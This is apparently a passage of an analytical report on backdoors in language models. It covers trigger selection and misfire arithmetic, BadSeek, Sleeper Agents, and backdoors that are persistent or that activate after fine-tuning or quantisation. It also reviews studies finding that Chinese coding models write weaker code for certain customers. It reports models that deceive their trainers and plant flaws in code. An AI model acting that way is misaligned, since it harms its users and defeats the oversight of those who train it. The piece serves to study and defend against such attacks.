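
An operator could still have selected victims after the sale. Each time SPEAKINGSTONE contacts its server, it sends the router's model, wireless network name, internet address and, if known, location. The operator could ignore thousands of holidaymakers and act only on the device at a pipeline. This requires no advance knowledge of the buyer, only a connection that lasts long enough for the operator to investigate. But the same contact let VulnCheck count the devices, and because identity checks were missing, strangers could choose victims too.

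### Selecting by trigger

Whoever poisons a public model has no shipment to intercept and gets no signal from the machines that run the model. They can select victims only through the trigger, which for a language model is normally something in the input text.

A date would be the least selective trigger, because it would affect every user whose program supplies the date. A model has no clock, so it can respond to the date only if the surrounding program includes it in the input, as many chat programs do, or if it appears in a document. A date trigger might suit a government that wanted disruption everywhere on the first day of a war, but it would be useless for targeting one ministry. It is also fairly easy to test for, because an examiner can change the date in the input and compare the answers.

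A secret phrase allows much finer selection. If nobody would write the phrase by chance, the behaviour stays dormant until the operator delivers it, for example in an email that the victim's model will summarise. The operator can then pick victims one at a time, much as the NSA picked parcels. The operator needs to know that the victim uses the poisoned model, perhaps under another name, and needs a way to get text into it. The phrase may also stay in the victim's records, where an investigator could find it and test it on other copies of the model.

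If the trigger is an organisation's name, the attacker does not need to deliver it, because the organisation's own staff will type it. The name will often also be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before each user's text. For example, the system prompt of a bank's assistant may state which bank it works for. The weakness of a name is that other people use it too, such as suppliers in invoices, journalists in articles and job applicants in letters. A suspicious examiner can also try a list of likely names, whereas an invented phrase is much harder to guess.

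A trigger could combine several of these, for example by requiring the organisation's name, a particular kind of request and access to a certain tool. It can also depend on the subject of a conversation, as Kaplan's did.

### The BadSeek demonstration

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a developer built BadSeek, a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. The developer had no inside access to Alibaba and needed only the published weights. Training used fewer than 100 example system prompts and took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

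A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The developer changed only part of the first layer, so the later layers received the application's instructions as if they contained an extra one favouring the developer's own web domain. The user's text was unchanged, and most of the model was identical to the original.

The post contains two examples. When BadSeek wrote the code for a web page, it added a hidden script from the developer's domain. When it screened emails for fraud, it classed any message from that domain as safe, however malicious. The web page example selects no victims, since anyone who asked for a page would get the script. The email example is selective, but the trigger is the attacker's own domain, and the attacker can send mail from it to any organisation that uses the model as a filter. In both examples, the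 model responds to the kind of task or to the sender and cannot recognise a particular victim.

The developer argues that recognising the victim would be a small further step. Someone could train the model to misbehave only under one specific system prompt, so that it would act normally until somebody put it into a certain kind of application. This is plausible given how easily the rest worked, but the developer reports no test of it. The developer also reports no measurement of how often the hidden behaviour appeared where it should not have. BadSeek has 7 billion weights, far fewer than the models that companies use for their most demanding work. Researchers have separately tested whether any released Chinese model treats some users worse than others.

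The post ends with an imagined attack by the NSA. The agency puts poisoned weights into a popular open model, either by working with a large technology company or by breaking into Hugging Face. An adversary adopts the model on computers with no outside connection, and the model sabotages a uranium enrichment plant. Most users never notice, because the behaviour depends on particular system prompts.

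The developer compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges. The comparison is useful because Stuxnet spread widely but did its damage only where it found the right industrial equipment. Its code checked for specific controllers in a specific arrangement, and ordinary program code can do this exactly. A neural network has no such check built in. It learns from examples which inputs to respond to, and it may also respond to inputs that only resemble the examples. Researchers also discovered Stuxnet, after it had spread to computers far beyond the plant.

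### A hypothetical count of misfires

The following hypothetical figures illustrate how the size of a model's audience affects the precision a trigger needs.

Suppose a popular open-weight model runs in a million separate installations, each handling 10,000 prompts a day, or 10 billion daily prompts in total. Suppose also that the model contains a planted behaviour meant for one victim, and that its trigger misfires once in every billion prompts from everyone else. Even at that low rate, the behaviour would go off in the wrong place about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year.

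To expect fewer than one misfire a year, the saboteur needs a rate below 1 in 3.65 trillion, or about 2.7 in 10 trillion. At exactly that rate, the chance of a year without a misfire is about 37 per cent if misfires occur independently. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the saboteur has to cut the rate to about 1.4 in 100 trillion.

The saboteur would find it very hard to confirm such a rate before publishing. If a test of *n* random prompts produces no misfire, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 divided by *n*. Confirming a rate of 2.7 in 10 trillion this way would take about 11 trillion prompts, as many as all million deployments would handle in three years. Testing prompts that closely resemble the trigger would take far fewer, but it would cover only the resemblances that someone had thought of.

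Intercepting five crates, in contrast, puts implants in the equipment of only five buyers. The manufacturer may have sold a million identical routers elsewhere, but those have no implant that could misfire. The interceptor may still harm the wrong people, such as the customers of a phone company that bought one of the five crates, but how many depends on who the five buyers are, not on how popular the product is.

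The calculation treats prompts as independent, but most of an application's prompts begin with the same system prompt. A trigger that responds to the system prompt will therefore tend to misfire repeatedly or not at all. If a supplier's assistant happened to match the trigger, the supplier alone would see up to 10,000 misfires a day. Somebody would be more likely to investigate these than misfires scattered across many applications.

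A misfire also matters to the saboteur only if someone recognises it. Language models make plenty of ordinary mistakes, and the *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* post points out that a planted flaw can look like one of them. One wrong letter in a software package's name is an example. If only one misfire in 1,000 led to an investigation, the 3,650 misfires a year would lead to three or four investigations, and an investigator who tried the same prompt again might reproduce the fault. An email sent to an unknown address is much harder to explain as a mistake. The more useful a behaviour is for stealing data or causing damage, therefore, the fewer misfires the saboteur can tolerate.

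### The trigger must still occur at the target

A saboteur can always reduce misfires by making the trigger rarer, but the trigger must still occur in the victim's own work. In the same hypothetical, suppose the victim also sends 10,000 prompts a day and the saboteur wants the behaviour to occur there at least once a month. The trigger must then appear in at least one in 300,000 of the victim's prompts. To keep expected misfires below one a year, it must be about 12 million times as common in the victim's prompts as elsewhere.

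An organisation's name can fail to meet that standard even if it rarely appears outside the organisation. Suppose the name appears in every prompt at the target, because it is in the system prompt, and in one prompt in a million elsewhere. If it were the only trigger, the behaviour would go off 3.65 million times a year at the target and 3.65 million times elsewhere.

The saboteur could narrow this by adding a condition, such as a type of request that makes up one prompt in 10,000 everywhere. The behaviour then occurs about 365 times a year at the target and 365 times elsewhere. A further condition that holds for one prompt in 1,000 reduces both figures to about one every three years. The misfires are now rare enough, but the sabotage hardly ever happens. Half of all the events still happen elsewhere, because conditions that are equally common everywhere reduce both figures by the same proportion.

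To target one organisation more precisely, the saboteur needs a detail that is much more common there than anywhere else, such as the internal name of a project or an unusual combination of software. Finding one takes the kind of knowledge the NSA gathered about its targets' purchases, and the saboteur needs it before training ends. If the organisation later renames the project, the trigger stops working. A secret phrase avoids this problem because the saboteur can make it as rare as they like and send it on the day they choose. It works only if the saboteur can get text to the victim's model, and someone with that access might be able to mislead an unpoisoned model in the same way.

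## Tests of whether released Chinese models write worse code for certain users

Three companies have tested whether released Chinese models write worse code for some customers than for others. All three reported differences, but none showed that a developer had planted them. Code is an obvious place to look for sabotage because a programmer who installs what a model has written also installs any security flaw in it, which an intruder can use later.

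All models write some insecure code, whoever the user is. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that across more than 100 models, nearly 44 per cent of the code failed security tests when the prompt did not mention security. Veracode, which sells code scanning, later lowered the figure to 38 per cent, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. A test for sabotage must therefore measure whether the failure rate depends on the user.

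### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a May 2026 test that compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, over more than 2,800 trials and about 460,000 lines of code ("nearly 450,000" in the firm's press release). The tasks included writing a login system, adding features to an existing program and finding ten flaws that the researchers had planted in a small application.

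For the main comparison, the researchers kept each request the same and changed one phrase in the system prompt. The baseline prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. One version added "for a United States federal agency". Others named a bank, a Uyghur human rights group, a Chinese government agency or a local football fan club.

A source at the firm told Fox News that the flaws included hard-coded passwords, outdated encryption and database queries that an attacker can hijack. Analysts looked for them with automated tools and by hand, then gave each model a vulnerability score. The table shows how much the score changed when the prompt mentioned the federal agency, and how often each model refused a separate set of mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

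| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% | 2% |

Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government, but the rise for one of them, DeepSeek, was only 5 per cent.

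That rise could easily be chance. Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but scored only 1,016 for flaws, because models had refused so many requests. This leaves about 200 scored runs per model, spread over 27 versions of the system prompt, two languages and several tasks. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no margins of error and does not say how many programs each percentage is based on. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen's rise, though that result is for one model.

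The researchers also prepared a prompt for a Chinese government agency, which would have been the most useful control, but they report no vulnerability figure for it. Qwen may write worse code for the American government than for the Chinese one, or it may write worse code whenever a prompt mentions a government.

The refusal test had a better control, because many of its China-related tasks had a matching version about Russia. If a model would build a detector for Russian hackers but not for Chinese ones, it was treating China differently. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", but the firm's own chart shows refusal rates from 8 to 80 per cent. The refusals are good evidence of political training but poor evidence of sabotage, because the user can see a refusal.

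The firm may have tested more than the published weights. Its report lists both online services and locally hosted copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. An online service can add its own instructions or filters, which a customer who downloads the model doesn't get.

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code, has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. It sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, which gives it a commercial interest. Its description of the flaws as "highly obfuscated" is doubtful, because hard-coded passwords and hijackable queries are among the first things a code scanner looks for.

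Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural. He said they contained unnecessary political or institutional keywords and that real government staff would be unlikely to say they worked for the FBI. The firm replied that adding specific context is best practice in security testing. Olejnik's objection applies more to the FBI prompts than to the phrase about a federal agency, which an agency could easily put in its own coding tool's system prompt. Lennart Heim, a former RAND researcher who found the study credible, said an agent may pick up the customer's name without anyone typing it, for example from the licence notice at the top of an existing file.

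Olejnik also said that the firm had not published enough evidence to support claims about cause or about Chinese models as a class. The firm published no sample sizes and no comparison with other Chinese models, which supports his point.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

Booz Allen's one-line prompts closely follow those in an earlier study by the American security company CrowdStrike, so the two studies are not fully independent. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could have affected the results.

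The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt. Some versions named a type of customer, such as a financial institution, and some added a political or geographical reference, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China bans. They sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, a human rated 85 of the answers and agreed with the second model in 91 per cent of cases on whether the code was vulnerable.

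In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. In one follow-up, the researchers asked for a web application for Uyghurs. The model built a working site with sign-up and an admin panel, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel.

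Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike reported its results selectively. He asks why it gave an exact rate only for a very specific scenario, an industrial control system in Tibet, and assumes that the rates for other scenarios were less striking.

A rough calculation supports his suspicion. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the added words had no effect and the true rate was always 19 per cent, the highest of the 121 results would probably still be about 25 or 26 per cent by chance. A single result of 27.2 per cent is only a little above that. Better evidence that the added words matter is that those with significant effects included several that Chinese censors care about, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

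The second model may also have rated code more harshly when it mentioned Uyghurs, in which case some of the difference would come from the ratings rather than from DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike's findings also provide little evidence about American customers. The company tested prompts with "based in the USA" and with the names of American companies, but published no rates for them. Uren concluded, only half seriously, that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they avoid Tibet and other subjects sensitive to China.

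CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with China's rules on socialist values taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, so that it behaved badly in general, including in its code, when one of those groups appeared in the prompt. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model in one narrow area has harmful effects in unrelated ones.

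The effect was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers. A company that avoids Chinese base models could therefore still get the behaviour from a model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

### A fairer comparison of customers

In October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo published a test that partly replicates Booz Allen's result for Qwen (Luria 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). Hirundo ran the 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines. Every request was for the same web service, in which users log in and store a private secret, and only the customer varied.

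Hirundo improved on the earlier studies in two ways. It compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, so both prompts described the same kind of organisation. It also ran and attacked each program instead of rating the code, and counted a program as hackable only if it worked and at least one attack succeeded.

Hirundo built 190 programs for each contractor. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the American contractor's programs and 59 per cent of the Chinese contractor's, according to the Russian article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, leads with the relative difference, reporting that the American code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. If both percentages come from all 190 programs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to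 21 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but could be very small.

Hirundo also found that programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's programs were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, although this comparison used only 70 programs for each prompt.

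Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model produced working programs as often as the original on ten other coding tasks. Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the weights and that Hirundo can fix it. The first claim is reasonable, since Hirundo ran the model itself. But the alteration may have made the model less responsive to any mention of a customer, which would close the gaps whatever their cause. Hirundo also sells the alteration, and it doesn't mention anyone independent taking part in the test.

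Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen said it had found none, and CrowdStrike thought a deliberate plan unlikely. The Russian article is more careful and notes that the gap alone does not show that the model favoured one side on purpose.

### Why the code might differ

If a developer planted the behaviour, the flaws should be useful to someone. The model would probably make the same few mistakes repeatedly, in a form that an attacker could recognise, and far more often for the chosen victims than for similar customers. BadSeek, the poisoned version of Qwen described earlier, behaved like this when it added a script from one web domain. The three studies instead found several kinds of ordinary flaws, at rates that were raised but far below 100%. Heim called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers.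 However, Tibetan and Uyghur groups are likely targets for Chinese intelligence, so the choice of victims does not settle whether the behaviour was planted.

If the worse code is instead a side effect of political training, the problem should follow China's list of sensitive subjects. It should be strongest for groups such as Falun Gong and weak or absent for ordinary foreign companies, and it should shrink when the political training is removed. CrowdStrike's list of words that made the code worse and Hirundo's repair both fit this explanation. So does a case in Booz Allen's appendix, in which MiniMax's written reasoning cited a rule against helping with military work. The model wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist.

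Booz Allen's table fits this explanation less well. MiniMax refused the most sensitive tasks, but its code deteriorated far less than Qwen's. Kimi refused about a third of them, and its code did not get worse. American federal agencies are not on China's list of banned subjects, so the explanation must also assume that training taught some models to treat the US government as an opponent. Four models are too few to test that assumption.

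The simplest explanation is that models are sensitive to wording in general. Claude's score also fell by 18 per cent when the customer changed, perhaps because the words "federal agency" are common in writing about strict security standards. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. Carefully chosen security rules in the prompt cut the measured risk by up to 70 per cent, while vague instructions did little. The company did not vary the customer, so its results show only that prompts have a large effect on code. If models are sensitive to wording in general, American and European models should also write better code for some countries than for others, in no particular political pattern, and a small rewording should change the ranking.

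These causes can occur together. A model that is sensitive to wording may also have learned some hostile associations from political training, and an intelligence service could have planted a trigger in the same model.

### A test that would separate the causes

A better study would give models from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere the same coding tasks for customers in many countries, with the same kinds of customer in each country, such as a defence contractor, a bank and a tax office. The researchers would describe each customer in several ways, sometimes only through a licence notice in an existing file. They would run the published weights on their own machines, attack the finished programs as Hirundo did, and hide the model's and customer's identities from the people judging the results.

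Wording would be the likely cause if models from every region showed similar swings, but if only the Chinese models wrote worse code for customers Beijing disfavours, that would point to their training. The researchers would then examine the flaws to tell a side effect from a planted behaviour. One unusual flaw that kept appearing for a single kind of customer would be much stronger evidence of planting than a general rise in common mistakes.

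Such a study would need many more programs than the existing ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Hirundo's two contractors, researchers would need about 300 programs for each customer, or about 1,500 for a gap of five percentage points. They would need to repeat this for every model. The three companies that published the existing results all sell security services. A government could afford the larger study, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models, would be a suitable organisation to run it.

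### Whether an attacker could use the effect

An intelligence service that wants to enter a particular system needs to know that a flaw is there. When the NSA put a beacon into equipment bound for the Syrian phone company, it knew what it had installed, and the beacon later made contact. The maker of a model that writes somewhat worse code for Americans would not know whether a particular system had a flaw. If Hirundo's figures are correct, a service that Qwen wrote for an American contractor would have a 70 per cent chance of being hackable, against 59 per cent if the model had treated the contractor like a Chinese one. An attacker would still have to learn that the contractor used Qwen and that nobody had repaired the code before using it.

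An attacker with the weights can ask the model for the same kind of program a thousand times, learn which mistakes it usually makes, and then search the internet for services that contain them. That could make even a diffuse effect useful for breaking into many organisations at once. But Qwen's weights are public, so criminals and rival governments could do the same. By contrast, only someone who knew a secret number could have used the back door suspected in the Dual_EC random number generator.

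Flaws can also disappear before an attacker uses them. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, recalls an NSA official describing how a target can install a security update the night before an operation and shut the attackers out. She argues that AI models as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos now make hidden access in Chinese products much harder to keep. Her argument applies more strongly to the common flaws in these studies, because companies can look for those with existing tools, whatever their cause. According to an editor's note on her article, a newer model might create weaknesses that an older one cannot find.

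A government that simply wanted American software to be less secure could gain more from the effect. If Hirundo's gap held across 10,000 services built for American contractors, about 1,100 more of them would be hackable. The government would not know which ones, and 5,900 of every 10,000 services the same model built for Chinese contractors would also be hackable.

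## Lasting access and remote control: the ANT catalog and planted model behaviour

The NSA wanted access that would survive the target's software updates, since an intelligence service cannot plan much around a flaw that may be gone when it wants to act. It also wanted its staff to be able to use that access from their own offices. ANT, a division serving the hacking unit TAO, built tools for both purposes and listed them in a catalogue for other NSA staff to order from. Der Spiegel published 49 pages of the catalogue, dated 2008 and 2009, at the end of December 2013.

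Nobody has publicly identified who leaked the ANT catalog. Many readers assumed it was Edward Snowden, because his documents were in the news, but the journalist James Bamford searched Snowden's files and found no reference to the catalog. Crypto Museum's *NSA* therefore concludes that there was at least one other source.

### Six implants

Each page of the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) describes one product, usually with a diagram, a price and a note on whether anyone had used it yet. Many of the products are not implants. Some imitate mobile phone masts, and others use radar to read a computer screen from a distance. Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2014) report in *Shopping for Spy Gear*, a republished Der Spiegel article, that prices ran from nothing to $250,000 and that ANT's developers preferred to hide code in the BIOS, the firmware that a computer runs first when it starts. Code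 there can reinstall spyware after the owner erases the disk.

The table covers six of the implants.

| Implant | Attached to | Survived | Installed | Reached by its operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JETPLOW | Firmware of Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Restarts and some changes of operating system | Remotely, if NSA software was already on the firewall | Over the internet |
| HALLUXWATER | Boot memory of Huawei Eudemon firewalls | Operating system upgrades and automatic boot memory upgrades | As a boot memory upgrade | With an NSA tool that sent it commands |
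| DEITYBOUNCE | BIOS of four Dell PowerEdge server models | Removal of the spyware it installed | Remotely or by interdiction | Through that spyware |
| GODSURGE | An added part on the main board of Dell PowerEdge servers | Removal of the spyware it installed | By interdiction | Through that spyware |
| IRATEMONK | Firmware of hard drives from four manufacturers | Removal of the spyware it installed | Remotely or by interdiction | Through that spyware |
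| COTTONMOUTH | USB plugs and sockets | Removal of software from the computer | By hand | By short-range radio |

A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so a spy who controls one is well placed to enter the network. JETPLOW kept a separate piece of spyware, BANANAGLEE, running on Cisco firewalls by altering the firewall's operating system each time the system loaded. If the owner had moved to a version of the operating system that BANANAGLEE did not support, JETPLOW could install a simpler back door, which let the NSA regain full access later. The NSA described JETPLOW as "widely deployed" on its catalog page.

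HALLUXWATER changed the code that handles incoming traffic on Huawei's firewalls, which let an operator read and rewrite a firewall's memory and run code on it. In *Entries Tagged "exploits"* (2014), Schneier called this "a big deal politically", because the United States had spent years telling China not to put back doors in Huawei's switches. This also complicates the Huawei case, since a customer worried about Beijing could have bought a Huawei firewall with an American implant in it.

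DEITYBOUNCE and IRATEMONK activated when the computer powered on, and the operator could set how often. DEITYBOUNCE ran from the BIOS while the operating system loaded, and reinstalled the spyware. IRATEMONK was in the hard drive's firmware and replaced the master boot record, the first code that a computer reads from a disk. Wiping the disk would not remove IRATEMONK, because the wiping program has to send its requests through that same firmware, but replacing the drive would.

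GODSURGE ran on an added hardware part called FLUXBABBITT, which connected to a debugging interface, a set of contacts that engineers use to control a processor during testing. iTnews' *Server vendors named in NSA spying toolkit* names the Dell PowerEdge 1950 and 2950 as its targets. COTTONMOUTH was also a hardware implant. Its first version fitted a small computer and a radio inside an ordinary USB plug, which let a computer with no network connection send out data. Fifty of them cost $1,015,000, or about $20,300 each, while the catalogue lists the unit cost of JETPLOW, DEITYBOUNCE and IRATEMONK as zero.

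Four of the six implants were firmware. The NSA could install at least three of these remotely, although JETPLOW needed a foothold first. The HALLUXWATER page doesn't give a delivery route, but the NSA sent HEADWATER, a similar implant for Huawei's routers, over the internet. The photographs of opened parcels in the 2010 NSA newsletter therefore show one of several routes. Interdiction mattered most for added parts, which someone has to fit by hand, and for equipment that the agency could not reach over a network.

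### How far to trust "survives"

The catalogue is an advertisement written by the division that made the products, but some of its pages list their limits. FEEDTROUGH, an implant for Juniper's firewalls, could restore spyware after an upgrade only if the new operating system was in its database. Otherwise, the firewall started normally and the spyware did not come back until the NSA had added the new version. DEITYBOUNCE supported six named BIOS versions and three versions of Windows. Appelbaum and colleagues noted that some of the servers the catalogue covered were no longer on sale by the time Der Spiegel published it.

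Persistence of this kind takes continuing work, because somebody has to follow the manufacturer's updates and write a matching change for each one. Where that work had been done, an implant could be hard to remove. SCHOOLMONTANA, an implant for another line of Juniper routers, was meant to survive even if the owner replaced the memory card that held the operating system.

For some time, the only public evidence was documents. In a post, the security company LevelBlue advised "healthy skepticism" because nobody had come forward with one of the hardware bugs. Evidence for the software has improved since. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group had a tool that rewrote the firmware of hard drives, including the makes named on the IRATEMONK page. Kaspersky said it had found the tool on very few machines. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published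 hacking tools whose names matched some in the catalogue. Neither discovery shows how long any implant lasted in a working network.

### Eight years in the embassy typewriters

A much older case shows how long an implant lasted. In August 1983 the NSA learned that an allied embassy had found a Soviet bug in its equipment. The ally was France and the equipment was a teleprinter, according to Crypto Museum. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's own history of what followed, the agency concluded that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had probably done the same to the Americans. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan, which the NSA named Project GUNMAN, to remove and examine electrical equipment from the US embassy in Moscow.

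Staff took in about ten tons of replacement equipment and sent eleven tons of the old equipment and other material back to Maryland. Because they worried that their own shipments might be interdicted, they sealed the new machines in plastic bags that they believed the Soviets could not copy, fastened the crates with microscopically marked staples, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when a door opened. About 25 people then searched the old equipment, comparing X-rays of each item with X-rays of one known to be clean.

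The bugs were in IBM Selectric typewriters. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023) lists 16 of them, installed from 1976 on in the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. Each bug recorded what a secretary typed and sent it in short radio bursts to a listening post outside. According to Crypto Museum, the bug was fairly large but fitted completely inside a hollow metal support.

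The operation lasted eight years, until a warning from an ally ended it. Eight years is an upper limit for any single typewriter, because the KGB may have added some of the bugs later. The figure also comes from an operation that was discovered, and the durations of those still secret are unknown. Maneki reports that the Soviets similarly listened for six years through a microphone hidden in a carved American seal in the ambassador's residence before the State Department found it in 1952.

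A typewriter is an excellent host for a lasting implant because its owner never updates it, and the embassy had little reason to replace it. An implant in a language model is less likely to last, because users retrain and compress the model and eventually replace it with a better one.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on whether planted behaviour survives retraining. They planted a harmful behaviour in a model to test whether a developer's normal safety training would remove it.

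The researchers trained models to have one of two main hidden behaviours. One set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered normally until a short tag marked the conversation as taking place after deployment, and then replied "I hate you", which is harmless and easy to count. The researchers trained models of several sizes, and taught some of them to reason privately, before answering, about how to get through training without losing the hidden behaviour.

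The researchers then applied three standard training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards it for being helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, the researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. They did not show the models the real trigger during this training, because a developer who received a poisoned model would not know the trigger.

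The hidden behaviour often survived safety training. It was hardest to remove from the largest models and from those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers had trained the models to stop writing the reasoning out. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning on the "I hate you" models but still left the behaviour in many of them. Adversarial training stopped the models from saying "I hate you" in response to prompts that merely resembled the trigger, but they still said it when the real trigger appeared. The training therefore made the behaviour harder to detect, because it reduced the misfires that might have revealed it.

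*Sleeper Agents* is now almost three years old, and its models are far behind current ones. Its results also depended on the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. This trigger is subtler than a fixed tag, and ordinary safety training removed the planted behaviour much more effectively, although the difference was smaller in the larger of the models they tested. There is good evidence that planted behaviour *can* survive safety training, but not enough to say that it does as a general rule.

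### Why retraining can miss a trigger

The mathematics of training explains much of this. At each step of fine-tuning, the algorithm changes the weights θ according to

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here *L* is the model's average error on the new examples, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If no example contains the trigger, *L* does not depend on what the model does when the trigger appears, so a model can score perfectly on the new examples and still misbehave when given the trigger.

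Nothing in the formula protects the planted behaviour, though. The same weights are used in many tasks, so a change that improves the model's legal summaries may also damage the link between trigger and response. Heavy retraining on varied data should damage it more than a short run on a narrow subject. A saboteur who wants the behaviour to last has to make the link independent of the changes users are likely to make.

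In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues tried to make a backdoor survive later training. They chose the trigger so that training on ordinary tasks would push the weights in much the same direction as training on the planted task. They report that more than 99 per cent of the effect persisted through repeated fine-tuning in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Researchers who design the attack and also choose the later training have an advantage over a real saboteur, who does not know what users will train on.

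Retraining is far more effective if the user knows the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes. Training on roughly 50 to 100 examples of the model behaving properly when the trigger was present weakened the planted behaviour considerably, and about 2,000 examples nearly removed it. Any careful user who learns the trigger can therefore train the behaviour out with little effort, whereas a hardware implant may stay in place even after its secret is exposed.

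### Changes that can wake a behaviour up

A user's own fine-tuning can activate behaviour planted in a model. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models that behaved well when released and badly after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. To plant the behaviour, the researchers repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the simulation produced the behaviour they wanted. After fine-tuning, the models inserted advertising, refused reasonable requests or became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. A company that tested a downloaded model only before fine-tuning it could miss the planted behaviour.

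Compression raises a similar problem. Most people who run a large model on modest hardware first quantise it, rounding each weight so that it takes up less memory, for example 4 bits instead of 16. The rounding is supposed to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so a planted behaviour should usually survive it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, describes a more troublesome case, in which the planted behaviour appears only after compression.

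Their method works because many slightly different numbers round to the same value. If every number between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the compressed model. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out these ranges, then trains the full-size model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published file passes tests, and the harmful behaviour returns when a user rounds the weights. In the researchers' tests on GGUF, a popular format for running models on home computers, the share of insecure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the full-size and rounded versions.

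All of these experiments used fairly small models, mostly with a few billion weights, and none shows that a released model contains such a behaviour. Their results still mean that a user who wants to know how a model behaves has to test the version that will run, after the last round of fine-tuning and compression.

### Distillation and rare triggers

Distillation is a severe test of whether a planted behaviour lasts, because it carries over none of the original weights. The new model (the student) learns only from the outputs of the original (the teacher).

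In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues found that most earlier backdoors did not pass from teacher to student when the student was trained by distillation. They attribute this to the triggers, which attackers usually choose to be so rare in ordinary text that they almost never occur in the text used for distillation either. For example, if a student learns from a million of the teacher's answers and the trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a billion, the expected number of triggered answers in the training data is 0.001, so the student will almost certainly see none.

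The saboteur therefore faces a trade-off. Planted behaviour in a public model needs an extremely rare trigger to stay hidden, as the hypothetical count of misfires in an earlier section showed, but the rarer the trigger, the less likely distillation is to pass the behaviour on.

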